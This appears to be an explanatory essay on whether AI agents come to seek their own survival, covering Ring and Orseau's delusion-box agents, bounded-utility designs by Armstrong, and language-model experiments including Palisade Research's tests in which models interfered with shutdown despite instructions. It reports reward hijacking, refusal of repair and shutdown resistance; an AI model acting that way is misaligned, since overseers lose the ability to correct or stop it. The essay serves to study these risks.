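The assistant can earn rewards only by satisfying its user. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider what happens if an agent can reward itself. They give four idealised agents a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent change the signals it receives from the world.

| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
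|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward signals | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | Signals showing that it has reached a goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | To predict its signals correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | To learn as much as it can about the world | Not consistently |

The reward-seeker sets its reward to 1, the highest possible value, at every step. Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program. In their special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box produce zeros. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 whenever its program is intact and less than 1 otherwise. An agent that wants only to keep its original program has the same utility function, so the two make the same choices.

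This agent already gets as much reward as it can in each step, but it always wants another step. It cares about nothing in the world except threats to its program. Because it always looks the same number of steps ahead, it could refuse a slightly risky repair forever, like the patient who kept moving her horizon.

Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" and "arguments" because they can't prove all of them rigorously. The result concerns an agent that already knows how its world works, but they expect an agent that has to learn about its world to end up behaving in much the same way. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposes a different idealised learner, cites their work for the claim that an agent of this kind eventually hijacks its own rewards.

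The knowledge-seeker has to keep its program to go on learning, but it gains nothing from merely staying intact. It therefore doesn't become a survival agent, and it may take risks to see more of the world. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because blocking out the world would make its signals perfectly predictable but would also stop it from seeing dangers coming.

An agent that wants only to survive can also become too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks the action is likely enough to get it deleted, it never takes that action again. If the action later becomes safe, or even the best way to survive, the agent won't find out.

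### Keeping within a range

Animals keep their body temperature and blood sugar within a range rather than maximising them, and designers can build machines that do the same. In one proposed design, the agent has internal levels, such as energy, and gets permanently stuck if it fails to look after them. It chooses goals by how much control they leave it over what happens next, rather than by adding up rewards. Because it tries to keep as much control as possible, it avoids states that would amount to death.

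Whether such an agent ever has enough safety depends on how far ahead it looks. If it reacts only to its present energy level, it will eat when it is low and then stop, but it may starve in winter. With a 99% chance of staying within its range each day, its chance of staying there for a whole year is under 3%. If it cares about the year, it should store food, which might raise its daily chance to 99.9% and its yearly chance to 69%. It will then want 99.99%. An agent that plans to remain in range forever wants ever more safety, just as a survival maximiser does.

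In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong tried giving an agent an upper limit on expected utility as well as a lower one. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the agent might aim for a survival probability between 90% and 95%. Unlike a satisficer, it can't simply turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser might go above 95%.

One reader asked what would stop the agent from collecting enormous resources to make sure it stayed within the band. Armstrong replied that nothing would stop the agent from doing this, but nothing would require it to either. He also pointed out that the agent could combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency, such as building a perfect fortress and then taking a 7% risk of death, which would give it a 93% chance of survival.

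The agent may also prefer not to learn more about its chance of survival. Suppose it estimates that chance at 92%, and a medical scan would change the estimate to either 99% or 50%. Both figures fall outside the band, so it has a reason to refuse the scan. Armstrong admits that this design is highly unstable and that an agent built this way would usually rewrite itself as something else.

### What language models do

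Experiments can show whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, act to preserve themselves. To interpret the results, we need to know whether anyone told the model to survive.

Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, gave three agents the aim of staying alive in a text adventure game whose scenarios became harder. One agent ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and the other two used different statistical methods. When Waldner and Miikkulainen scored the agents' choices, they found that the agents ignored ethical considerations as the danger increased. They conclude that designing agents to put survival first may make unethical decisions more likely.

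This shows how an agent may behave when survival is its assigned goal, but not whether a language model would adopt that goal on its own. The scenarios also became harder as they became more dangerous. Researchers could give the same scenarios to agents with a different goal to find out how much of the change came from the survival goal.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested models that nobody had told to survive. It gave them simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in some conditions up to 97% of the time, even when told not to. Researchers at Google DeepMind who examined an earlier version of the experiment suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority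 over finishing the tasks, the models they tested stopped interfering.

A model that interferes with its shutdown to finish its tasks is treating survival as a means, like the machine that aims to recount its paperclips. Researchers could test this by trying to shut the model down after its last task. It should no longer interfere if its only goal was to finish, but it still would if survival was a goal in itself.

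To find out whether a model pursues ever-higher chances of survival, researchers could adapt the test for satiation in people. They could let the model give up part of its score to lower the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 1%, then from 1% to 0.1%. Once it stopped making these trades, they could offer it the next reduction for free.
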